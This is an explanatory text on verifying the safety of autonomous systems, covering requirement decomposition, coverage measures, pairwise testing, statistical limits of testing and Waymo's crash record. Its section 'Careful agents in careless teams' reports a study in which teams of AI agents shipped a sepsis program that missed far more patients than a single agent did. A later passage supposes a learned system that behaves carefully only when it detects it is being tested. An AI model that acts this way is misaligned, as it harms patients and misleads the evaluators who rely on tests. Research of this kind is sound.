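Sun and colleagues tried this on a car's cruise control. The car starts at between 23 and 30 metres per second, and the driver sets a speed of around 35. The car's speed must stay between 20 and 40 metres per second for 100 seconds, and between 33.5 and 36.5 after the first 20 seconds. They calculated that, for any car weighing between 900 and 1,100 kilograms, the speed would stay between about 22.0 and 36.2 throughout, and between 33.7 and 36.2 after 20 seconds. The design therefore met the requirement by a small margin.

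They then varied what the suppliers could provide. An engine with a torque of up to 250 newton-metres was compatible with everything else. When they lowered the limit to 180, the calculation showed that the car could not exceed 33 metres per second, so it needed a different engine. When they also changed the permitted range of air resistance, no set of values satisfied all the equations. In a real project, engineers might not have discovered either conflict until they put the parts together.

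The program produced contracts for six of the eight functions in the design. Sun and colleagues could not assign the other two, which concerned the car's speed and the control signal, to any part because both depend on the behaviour of the whole car over time. Some of the requirement therefore still applied to the whole car, much as Leveson would expect, even though the study was meant to show how to divide a requirement.

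The equations also have no term for hills, so the mathematical guarantee applies only to a flat road. The robot's brake contract has the same omission. The method couldn't detect it because the program checks the contracts only against the designer's equations. Sun and colleagues add that continuous ranges of numbers don't suit every requirement. Many systems go through sequences of distinct events, as the delivery robot does at a crossing, so for now their approach seems better suited to the robot's brakes than to its decisions.

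### Estimating long journeys from short ones

Engineers can also split the journey into short stretches. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (October 2026), Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues asked whether simulations of short stretches of road could predict what a car would do on a longer, unsimulated drive.

One study used four building blocks: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. It ran 1,000 simulations of a car with a learned controller on each. Estimating what would happen on a straight road followed by an intersection required solving two problems at the join.

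The first problem was that a rule can depend on earlier events. One of their rules allowed the car to come almost to a halt no more than once. A car that has already done so on the straight road may not do it again in the intersection, so the calculation for the intersection has to take the earlier stop into account. The second problem was that cars leaving a straight road may be going faster than the cars in the separate intersection simulations. Pomalapally and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the intersection runs that began the way cars actually leave the straight road.

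They tested the method on 28 cases, combining seven longer drives with four rules about speed and steering, and compared each estimate with 1,000 simulations of the full drive. On average, the estimates differed from the simulation results by about 4 percentage points. For a drive with five road sections, the estimated chance of obeying a rule against driving slowly for too long was 38.19%, and the full simulations gave 38.20%. The largest error was nearly 12 points, for a rule about holding a sharp turn when the road sections came in random order.

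The errors were systematic. Two safety rules and five drives with a fixed order gave ten cases, and in nine of them the estimate overstated the car's chance of obeying the rule, which is the wrong direction for a safety argument.

The main advantage is speed, because engineers can simulate the short stretches in parallel and reuse the results for any number of drives. In 15 minutes, the method produced an average of 14.6 times as many simulated runs as simulating full drives did. Its estimates were also closer to the values it would reach with more data, with an average gap of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the full simulations. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computing time, the gaps were nearly equal, at 3.8 and 3.9 points. The method could therefore be very useful to a delivery company with thousands of routes, though of little use to a team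 that cares about only one.

The method assumes that the controller decides only from the current situation and has no memory. Uber's software in Tempe violated this assumption, because its prediction depended on whether it had kept its record of the woman's earlier positions. The method also assumes that the simulations of each stretch include the speeds and directions with which cars arrive from the previous one. If every car in the intersection simulations starts slowly, reweighting the results cannot show what a fast car does. None of the four rules was about collisions. An error of 4 percentage points is tolerable for an event that happens in a third of drives, but far too large for one that should happen once in a million drives.

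### Careful agents in careless teams

All these ways of splitting give each part, or each team of engineers, a smaller job. A recent experiment on AI agents suggests that this can itself make the result less safe, even when each agent would have behaved well alone. These agents are language models that can write files, run programs and carry out tasks by themselves. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already reported that groups of such agents can misbehave although each one has had safety training. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the reason.

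The researchers gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different agent, which is a small-scale example of flow-down. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues set these targets so that no program could meet both, which forced the agents to choose between safety and cost. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else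 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught, and they ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the other programming job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or from a team on a different job, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would perform.

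Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. This table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 |

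The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Only combining a safety lead with a written specification reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level. The lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file in it.

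The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own modules, and were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Once they took account of whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The specification seems to have worked differently, since it hardly affected how often agents tested the program and probably made them more cautious within their own modules.

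This is good evidence for Leveson's view that somebody has to control safety at the level of the whole system, but the situation was unusual because the two goals were incompatible. A lower safety score therefore meant that the team had chosen a cheaper compromise, not that it had made a mistake. All five models came from one company, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, also classified the behaviour in the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

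The explanation also fits the sepsis job better than the news job. The teams that recommended articles also tended not to test and repair the whole program, but this consistently explained part of the safety gap only with Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.6, the team still scored 8 points below the single agent even when it had both a lead and a specification.

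## Choosing which cases to test

However the delivery robot's designers split the requirement, most parts still have more cases than anyone can run. The test team has to choose some of them and then say how thorough the choice was. It usually gives a coverage figure, which depends on what the team listed. Four kinds of list are common:

| List | What 100% means for the robot | Who writes the list |
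|---|---|---|
| Code | The tests have run every part of the program | The programmers, by writing the program |
| Requirements | The tests have checked every written requirement | The engineers who derive the requirements |
| Scenarios | The tests have played out every chosen sequence of events | Safety analysts or test engineers |
| Situations | The tests have put the robot in every listed kind of surroundings | Whoever describes the surroundings |

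### How aviation counts code

The simplest measure of code coverage is the share of lines that the tests have run at least once. This measure is weak because a line can work in one circumstance and fail in another. Aviation has a stricter rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests of safety-critical software for commercial transport aircraft must achieve MC/DC, and that many developers find the rule difficult to meet and the cost exorbitant.

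Imagine that the robot's program contains the rule "cross if the signal is green, the road is clear and the operator has not ordered a stop". Its three conditions have eight combinations. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself, and four are enough:

| Signal green | Road clear | No stop order | Robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
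| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |

Each of the last three tests changes one condition from the first test, which changes the decision. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, gives the general rule that *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, although they have 2ⁿ combinations. A decision with ten conditions could therefore need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

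However, the list of conditions comes from the program. If the programmer forgot to check whether the road is clear, the rule has only two conditions. Three tests are then enough for full MC/DC, and none of them has to include a vehicle.

### The snow that nobody wrote down

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, use the example of a courier robot on a fast road in cold weather to make a similar argument. The robot is watching for ice when the cars ahead of it crash. It steers off the road to avoid them, onto snow that it mistakes for soft, white grass. Because of the snow, it keeps sliding with its wheels locked, towards a crowd of children with a sledge.

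The team could have reached full coverage of the code without finding this fault. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, testers who try all three will run all the code that deals with weather, because none of it deals with snow. Full coverage of the requirements wouldn't help either if no requirement mentions snow. Testing with scenarios might work better, but Alexander and colleagues expect a team to write relatively few of them and to explore each one narrowly. They also warn that testers may make the same mistakes as programmers, and so miss the faults those mistakes cause.

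One proposed remedy is situation coverage. Testers list what the system's surroundings can contain, without looking at the software or its detailed requirements, and measure how much of that list the tests have covered. They judge each run against a high-level requirement, such as not hitting anyone. A failure can then show that a lower-level requirement is wrong or missing, so situation coverage can help with validation as well as verification.

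Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated car. If roads can meet only from the four compass directions, there are 15 possible junction shapes. Combining these with four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian) gives 60 combinations to test. Testing some of them might reveal a fault. For example, a car that ignores the length of lorries might start its own turn before a turning lorry has cleared the junction.

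They acknowledge several weaknesses. A team could tick all 60 boxes and still miss the lorry fault, because the boxes don't record the lorry's direction, its speed or the size of the junction. A computer told only to fill the boxes may do so with tests that are hardly worth running. Nobody knows how much confidence to place in a score below 100%. They also admit that it is harder to tell whether testing with the 60 boxes would find faults that other methods miss than whether it could find any. They therefore want testers to use situation coverage alongside other measures. Similarly, they call the rationale for trusting MC/DC "extremely flimsy" but consider its use in aviation justifiable as one part of a broader safety effort.

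Snow also has to be on the situation list. The method helps because someone listing kinds of weather is more likely to think of snow than someone reading the robot's code. The robot's table of ten factors includes snow, but not the illuminated advertisement from Tallinn.

### From a sentence to a test run

Scenario lists have another complication, which is that one line on the list can stand for infinitely many tests. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, describe three levels of detail that engineers use:

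- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child walks out from behind a parked van as the robot approaches".
- A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and ranges. The child's speed, for instance, might be anything from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, so that testers can run it. With a pass criterion added, it becomes a test case.

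Testers turn a logical scenario into concrete ones by picking values from each range, and a dangerous value may lie between two they picked. For example, a robot 70 centimetres long and 60 wide is travelling at 6 kilometres an hour. When the child sets off, the robot is 5 metres from the point where their paths cross, and the child is 3 metres from the robot's path. If the robot doesn't slow down, it will occupy that point from 3.0 to 3.4 seconds after the child sets off.

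Suppose the team tests children walking at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, which covers the range evenly. The slowest child reaches the robot's path after 6 seconds, when the robot has gone. The other two leave the path after 2.4 and 1.4 seconds, before the robot arrives. A robot that couldn't detect children would pass all three tests, yet it would hit a child walking at 1 metre per second.

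Smaller steps would close the gap but multiply the number of runs. Neurohr and colleagues discuss two other ways to choose the values. Testers can pick them in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, which makes the tests more realistic but may leave out rare, dangerous combinations. Testers can also have a computer search for the values that bring the vehicle closest to an accident. The search finds dangerous cases sooner, but only those that count as dangerous under the chosen measure, and it may settle on one dangerous region and miss another.

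The T-junction study in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* shows how small such a region can be. The study ran 1,880 simulations of a car approaching a junction where a truck blocks the road, varying the car's speed, the time left before a collision and the grip of the surface. An intermediate mode, meant to make a collision less severe, occupied only 1.9% of the feasible range of conditions. A much coarser set of tests could easily have missed it. The study reports 100% coverage, but only of its own list for that one junction.

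### Covering every pair

Once testers have divided every factor into levels, they can ask for less than every combination. Pairwise testing requires only that each pair of levels appear together in at least one test. For three yes-or-no factors, four tests achieve this instead of eight:

| Person hidden | Load | Operator link |
|---|---|---|
| yes | full | working |
| yes | empty | lost |
| no | full | lost |
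| no | empty | working |

Any two columns contain all four pairs. The same idea works for triples and larger groups, and the general name is *t*-way testing, where *t* is the group size.

The robot's ten factors have 92,160 combinations but only 485 pairs of levels, and each test contains 45 of those pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 20 tests, because each of the five kinds of road user must be tested in each of the four kinds of weather.

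A common way to build such a set is to add one factor at a time. The tester, or more often a program, writes down the 20 pairs of road user and weather as the beginnings of 20 tests. The next factor is path type, and in each test the program picks the path that adds the most pairs not yet covered. It continues like this through the other factors, and if any pairs are left at the end, it adds more tests. For the robot, a careful choice of levels fits all 485 pairs into exactly 20 tests. These are the four that involve a child:

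| Weather | Light | Path | Child is | Hidden | Signal | Load | Robot's fault | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dusk | narrow pavement | moving away | yes | none | empty | none | lost |
| rain | day | wide pavement | cutting across | no | out of order | full | dirty lens | working |
| snow | night | crossing | still | yes | red | full | dirty lens | lost |
| fog | dusk | driveway | approaching | no | green | empty | weak brakes | working |

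The test in fog has a green signal on a driveway, which makes no sense if signals matter only at crossings. The team can forbid such combinations, but it will then need more tests, even though fewer combinations remain. Each of the five kinds of road user must be tested at a crossing with a green signal, a red signal and a broken signal, in separate tests, which takes 15 tests. Each must also be tested on the three other types of path, which takes 15 more. A crossing with no signal needs one more test, so the minimum rises from 20 to 31.

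Covering larger groups costs more. If all combinations are allowed, the fewest tests possible is the product of the levels of the largest factors, so for triples it is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80:

| Groups covered | Fewest tests possible | Time at ten tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 20 | 2 days |
| Triples | 80 | 8 days |
| Fours | 320 | 32 days |
| Fives | 1,280 | about 4 months |
| Sixes | 3,840 | about a year |
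| All ten factors | 92,160 | about 25 years |

The minimum number of tests for pairs is achievable, but covering larger groups will probably take more than the minimum. The ten factors have 4,179 triples of levels, and 20 tests can contain at most 2,400 of them, so a pairwise set may well miss a fault that appears only when three particular levels coincide.

### How many factors does a failure need?

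Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many factors have to coincide before software fails. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied this using records of real failures, beginning with 15 years of medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device from those records that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Two factors triggered the failure, so a test set with every pair of levels would have included it, provided that the levels distinguished flows below 2.2 litres per minute from higher ones.

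The medical device failures each took between one and four factors to trigger, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. Across thousands of later failure reports, NIST found that all or nearly all failures took no more than six. This is encouraging for the robot's testers, because a set of tests covering every group of six might be as much as 24 times smaller than the full table. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports that in several NIST studies, such sets found as many faults as exhaustive testing did, using 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Testing only pairs is riskier. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite other investigations in which pairwise testing could have identified anywhere from 50% to 97% of the faults.

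It is unclear how far these results apply to an autonomous system, because none of them come from software trained to recognise pedestrians from pictures. The software that NIST lists for its early studies includes medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database. Another study used an aircraft collision-warning system in which researchers had planted the errors.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, say that testing every group of *n* parameters is effectively exhaustive if *n* or fewer can trigger any fault and the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They also limit the claim to variables with a small set of discrete values. A child's walking speed isn't such a variable, as the blind robot showed, and a delivery is a sequence of events.

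Testing sequences of situations adds few tests. With three situations in a row, testers can treat the child's movement at the first, second and third moments as three separate factors, and do the same for visibility and the signal. The robot then has 16 factors and about 94 million scenarios, but the minimum number of tests for covering every pair of values is still 20, because the two largest factors haven't grown. A real set might need somewhat more. However, failures may no longer depend on only a few of those factors. In Tempe, for example, the software's prediction depended on a series of changing labels.

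Programmers call a hard-to-reproduce fault a "Mandelbug" when its causes are so complex that the failure seems to come and go at random. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found some evidence that Mandelbugs tend to be triggered by more interacting factors than other faults. They expect *t*-way testing to find Mandelbugs only if the indirect factors, which might include the timing of events, are present during the test.

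The accident in Tallinn seems to fit the rule, since Starship's explanation named only three circumstances: the lighting, the advertisement and the alignment of the signals. A test set covering every combination of three circumstances would have included that case if all three had been on the list. But people usually explain accidents with a few factors, so the explanation is weak evidence that only three things had to coincide for the robot to misread the signal.

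### When one case can stand for another

The learned parts of the robot raise a more basic problem. An ordinary program checks a few conditions and acts on them, so the medical device would presumably have failed in any test with that altitude setting and a flow below 2.2 litres. A learned recogniser responds to the whole image, so with a dirty lens at night it might miss one child but detect another in a paler coat. Testers can therefore infer little from one test that contains the pair "dirty lens, night" about other tests that contain it.

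Every coverage figure depends on the assumption that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all the cases the test plan treats as equivalent. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. In the pairwise set, the only test with a child in fog also has dusk, a driveway, an empty robot and weak brakes. The table has 4,608 rows with a child in fog. If the team concludes from one pass that the robot copes with children in fog, it is assuming that the robot would also pass the other 4,607.

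For some components, engineers can check the assumption. One example, from *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021), is the controller for a driverless freight train. It receives the train's position, its speed and whether there is an obstacle, and chooses whether to accelerate, coast or brake. Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, but the controller compares them with only a few limits. Eder and colleagues used those comparisons to sort every possible input into 28 classes. One class contains every input with the power off, because nothing else matters then. Another covers a train that is going too fast and is still far from its destination.

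They needed about 600 tests, none longer than four steps, using a single example from each class wherever that class appeared. If the finished program makes the same comparisons as the model and has no extra internal states, any departure from the model will make it fail at least one test. Engineers can confirm both conditions by analysing the source code. They have then checked the uniformity assumption, and their 100% figure accounts for all the inputs.

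That result is for one module, and the short tests don't join up into a journey. In one of them, the train seems to jump close to its destination without approaching it. This tests whether the controller handles bad position data, but a real train doesn't travel that way. Eder and colleagues therefore build separate tests for whole journeys, which must obey the laws of motion, and expect that experts will always have to help choose them.

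A similar approach could probably work for the delivery robot's brake controller, but not for its camera software, because nobody can extract a short list of comparisons from it. Testers often make the weaker assumption that a small change in the circumstances causes only a small change in behaviour. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this is also doubtful for learned recognisers, since minor changes to the input can make them misclassify it.

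Testers can look for counterexamples by repeating the child-in-fog test and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the child's coat, the shop window or the colour of the van. If the robot stops in some runs and not in others, the cases don't belong together and the team needs a new factor. If the robot does the same thing in every run, that is weaker evidence that they belong together, because the detail that matters may be one that nobody varied. The number of runs needed for a given degree of confidence is a statistical question.

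Alexander and colleagues want a reason for each grouping before anyone relies on it in a safety argument. The reason might come from what has caused trouble for similar robots or from an abstract model of how a robot makes decisions. They also suggest planting faults in the robot's software to see whether the tests find them. This can expose a bad grouping, but they doubt it could ever justify a safety-critical claim by itself.

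### What recent driving studies counted

Coverage studies of self-driving cars from 2025 and 2026 show how much these figures depend on the list. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) say that testers usually count coverage one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three. The two researchers looked instead at how road users are positioned relative to each other, for example one car following another while a third comes the other way. They defined 18 such patterns and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from a simulator.

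The 18 patterns were meant to describe common traffic, but they accounted for 62% of the road users in the two collections. The simulator also produced the patterns in the wrong proportions. At intersections, a vehicle moving out of the lane ahead appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. One car following another was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. A team that counted only simulated kilometres would have missed these differences. They come from one team's traffic settings, so other simulations might match real streets better.

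Even with a good list, someone has to work out which items a drive has covered. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of self-driving vehicles and a list of 68 kinds of conflict between road users, which other researchers had drawn up to study human drivers. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene. Yildiz and colleagues trained an AI model that labels a scene from images and text in about 69 seconds, and a smaller model that takes about 7 seconds.

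The larger model's labels matched the reference labels exactly in 76.2% of the test scenes. In the rest, it added at least one wrong label or missed one. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the reference labels also came mostly from an automated program. These errors may not matter to a team with plenty of data, but a rare kind of conflict might appear in only a handful of scenes, and a few wrong labels could make an untested case look tested.

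A simulator that uses generative AI may not produce the scene a tester asked for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, which might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. Cui and colleagues therefore count separately what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and how much of that is valid evidence. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requested runs were complete and 56 were partial. In one group of runs, the driving software under test never responded, so counting requests would have included tests the software never took.

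In another experiment, Cui and colleagues used 1,219 alarming events from a traffic simulator, of which 690 were artifacts of the simulation, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. When they picked 100 events purely to cover as many categories as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artifacts. With their own method, which also takes realism into account and penalises likely artifacts, they got 99 valid failures and no artifacts, with nearly the same coverage (22.9% against 24.3%). The comparison favours their method somewhat, since it used their own judgements about which events were valid. The result is still a good reason to distrust a coverage figure when nobody has looked at the runs behind it.

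High coverage can also come from tests that are easy for the vehicle. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle*, placed simulated pedestrians beside a straight road and counted a test as interesting if one stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid them. Pedestrians who moved at random produced a very wide range of situations, but with one pedestrian in each test, only 3.8% of the tests were interesting. With a pedestrian trained by reward and penalty, the figure was 16.0%. The trained pedestrian produced a narrower range of situations, partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations to occur. With five pedestrians in each test, 22.8% of the tests were interesting when the pedestrians moved at random and 40.2% when they were trained.

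### When the tests shape the system

The uniformity assumption is less likely to hold when developers use the test cases to improve the system. If they train a robot on the same foam dummies they later test it with, it might learn to stop specifically for foam dummies. Its score would rise, but the tests would be a worse guide to how it behaves around children.

Testers can check for this by withholding some cases from the developers, such as dummies of a different size and material. If the robot does much worse with those, its score on the original dummies is poor evidence of how it would behave around children.

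A learned system might also behave differently in tests if it could recognise them. For example, if foam dummies appear only on the test track and the developers reward careful driving there, the robot might learn to drive carefully only when it detects a dummy. Testers then couldn't assume that it would behave the same way in use, however many situations they covered. They could add "being tested" as a factor with two levels, yes and no, but every test they ran would fall under "yes".

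## How much testing would show that the requirement is met

The delivery robot's designers could also test the requirement without breaking it into parts, by sending the robot on a large number of ordinary deliveries and counting the people it hurts. They wouldn't have to list combinations of circumstances or decide which cases can stand for others, because each circumstance would come up as often as it does in ordinary use. They would only have to define an injury and decide how many deliveries are enough.

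### The rule of three

Suppose that every delivery has the same small probability *p* of injuring someone, and that one delivery has no effect on the next. The probability that *n* deliveries injure no one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A clean record might be luck, so statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

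(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The test with the dummy required fifty clean runs, which puts the bound at about 6%. A robot that came too close in one run out of twenty would still pass that test about 8% of the time. Ten thousand deliveries without an injury are consistent with a rate as high as 300 injuries per million deliveries. If the limit is one per million, the company needs three million clean deliveries to show that it meets the limit.

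Leahy and colleagues used the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours. For this, the rule requires about three million accident-free hours of testing. One vehicle driving twelve hours a day would need 685 years to complete them, and a thousand vehicles would need 250 days.

Three million hours is enough only if there are no accidents. A single accident raises the total to about 4.7 million hours. The test also fails many vehicles that meet the requirement. A vehicle with one accident per two million hours is twice as safe as it has to be, but has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without one. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about one accident per 28 million hours.

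### Asking the same of every combination

As with the random poll earlier, the number of combinations doesn't affect the formula. If 3,000 deliveries chosen at random from real use all go well, the robot's average failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

However, an average can hide a bad case. Suppose one combination comes up in one delivery out of 10,000 and always ends in an injury. The chance that 3,000 deliveries would miss it altogether is about 74%. A team that wants a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every row of the robot's table has to do 3,000 clean runs for each row:

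92,160 × 3,000 = 276,480,000

At ten tests a day on a real pavement, the 276 million or so runs would take about 76,000 years. A thousand computers, each simulating one run a minute, could finish in 192 days, but some runs would almost certainly fail. Even a robot that failed only once in a million runs, a thousand times better than required, would fail about 276 times, and the team would have to do more runs in the rows where it failed.

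An injury rate of 1 in 1,000 is also poor, since it would allow a thousand injuries per million deliveries. Testing every row to a limit of one in a million would take 276 billion runs. When testers can safely treat two rows as one, they halve the work for those rows, so they are strongly tempted to group cases without a good reason.

### The limits on testing for very rare failures

Confirming aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates for software. They found that extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix errors would still require far too much testing.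 They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, but this helps only if the programs fail independently, and as with the two elevator channels, nobody could measure that independence at the level required.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that someone who knows only that a system has run for a given time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So a thousand hours without failure are a reason to expect about another thousand, but not a million. Someone with other evidence could start with more confidence, but then that evidence has to support most of the claim.

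*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car's makers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. They would need about 11 billion miles to show that it was 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

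Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would need 12.5 years to cover the shorter distance and 518 years to cover the longer one. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injury rates were more practical to test because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

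### Waymo's 271 million miles

Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its May 2026 recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Under Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, that many cars would need four months to drive the 275 million miles and about 14 years to drive the 11 billion.

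By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
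| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the last row includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. It takes its own crash counts from reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

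The weakest step may be the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human total by nearly half. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. The researchers examined Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. They removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo was the only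 company IIHS could assess this way, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says that without this data there is no standard way to compare companies' claims.

Whether this record would meet a numerical requirement depends on what counts as an accident. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Waymo therefore had about 17 injury crashes per million hours, but only 0.3 with a serious injury. It would exceed a limit of one accident per million hours if "accident" meant any injury crash, but meet the limit if only serious injuries counted. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate needed in safety-critical systems far lower, at around one in 100 million hours. Eleven million hours would be too few to confirm that rate even if there had been no failures.

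Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The crash record is a later check on whether that process worked, and Waymo doesn't present it as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### What three crashes can support

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans published a much less favourable comparison. They calculated that Waymo's cars were in crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire cars (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

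The claim was weak even before the retraction, because it rested on three Waymo crashes and 16 involving for-hire cars. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars. The crash killed someone in another car, and that car then bumped the Waymo.

Three crashes is also a very small sample. If a fleet has three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its expected number over that distance is about 0.6 to 8.8. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, rather than 1.5, even if the New York figure were exact. Waymo's own comparison also depends on three serious crashes, but the human figure there is 58, so even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer. A handful of events is enough to establish a twentyfold difference but provides almost no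 evidence about a difference of half.

The critics' other objection still stands, because Waymo compares itself with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, while a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional driver. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging, but asks for more miles in more conditions and for a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo replies that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover a wide enough range of crashes and miles.

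### Deaths, new cities and new software

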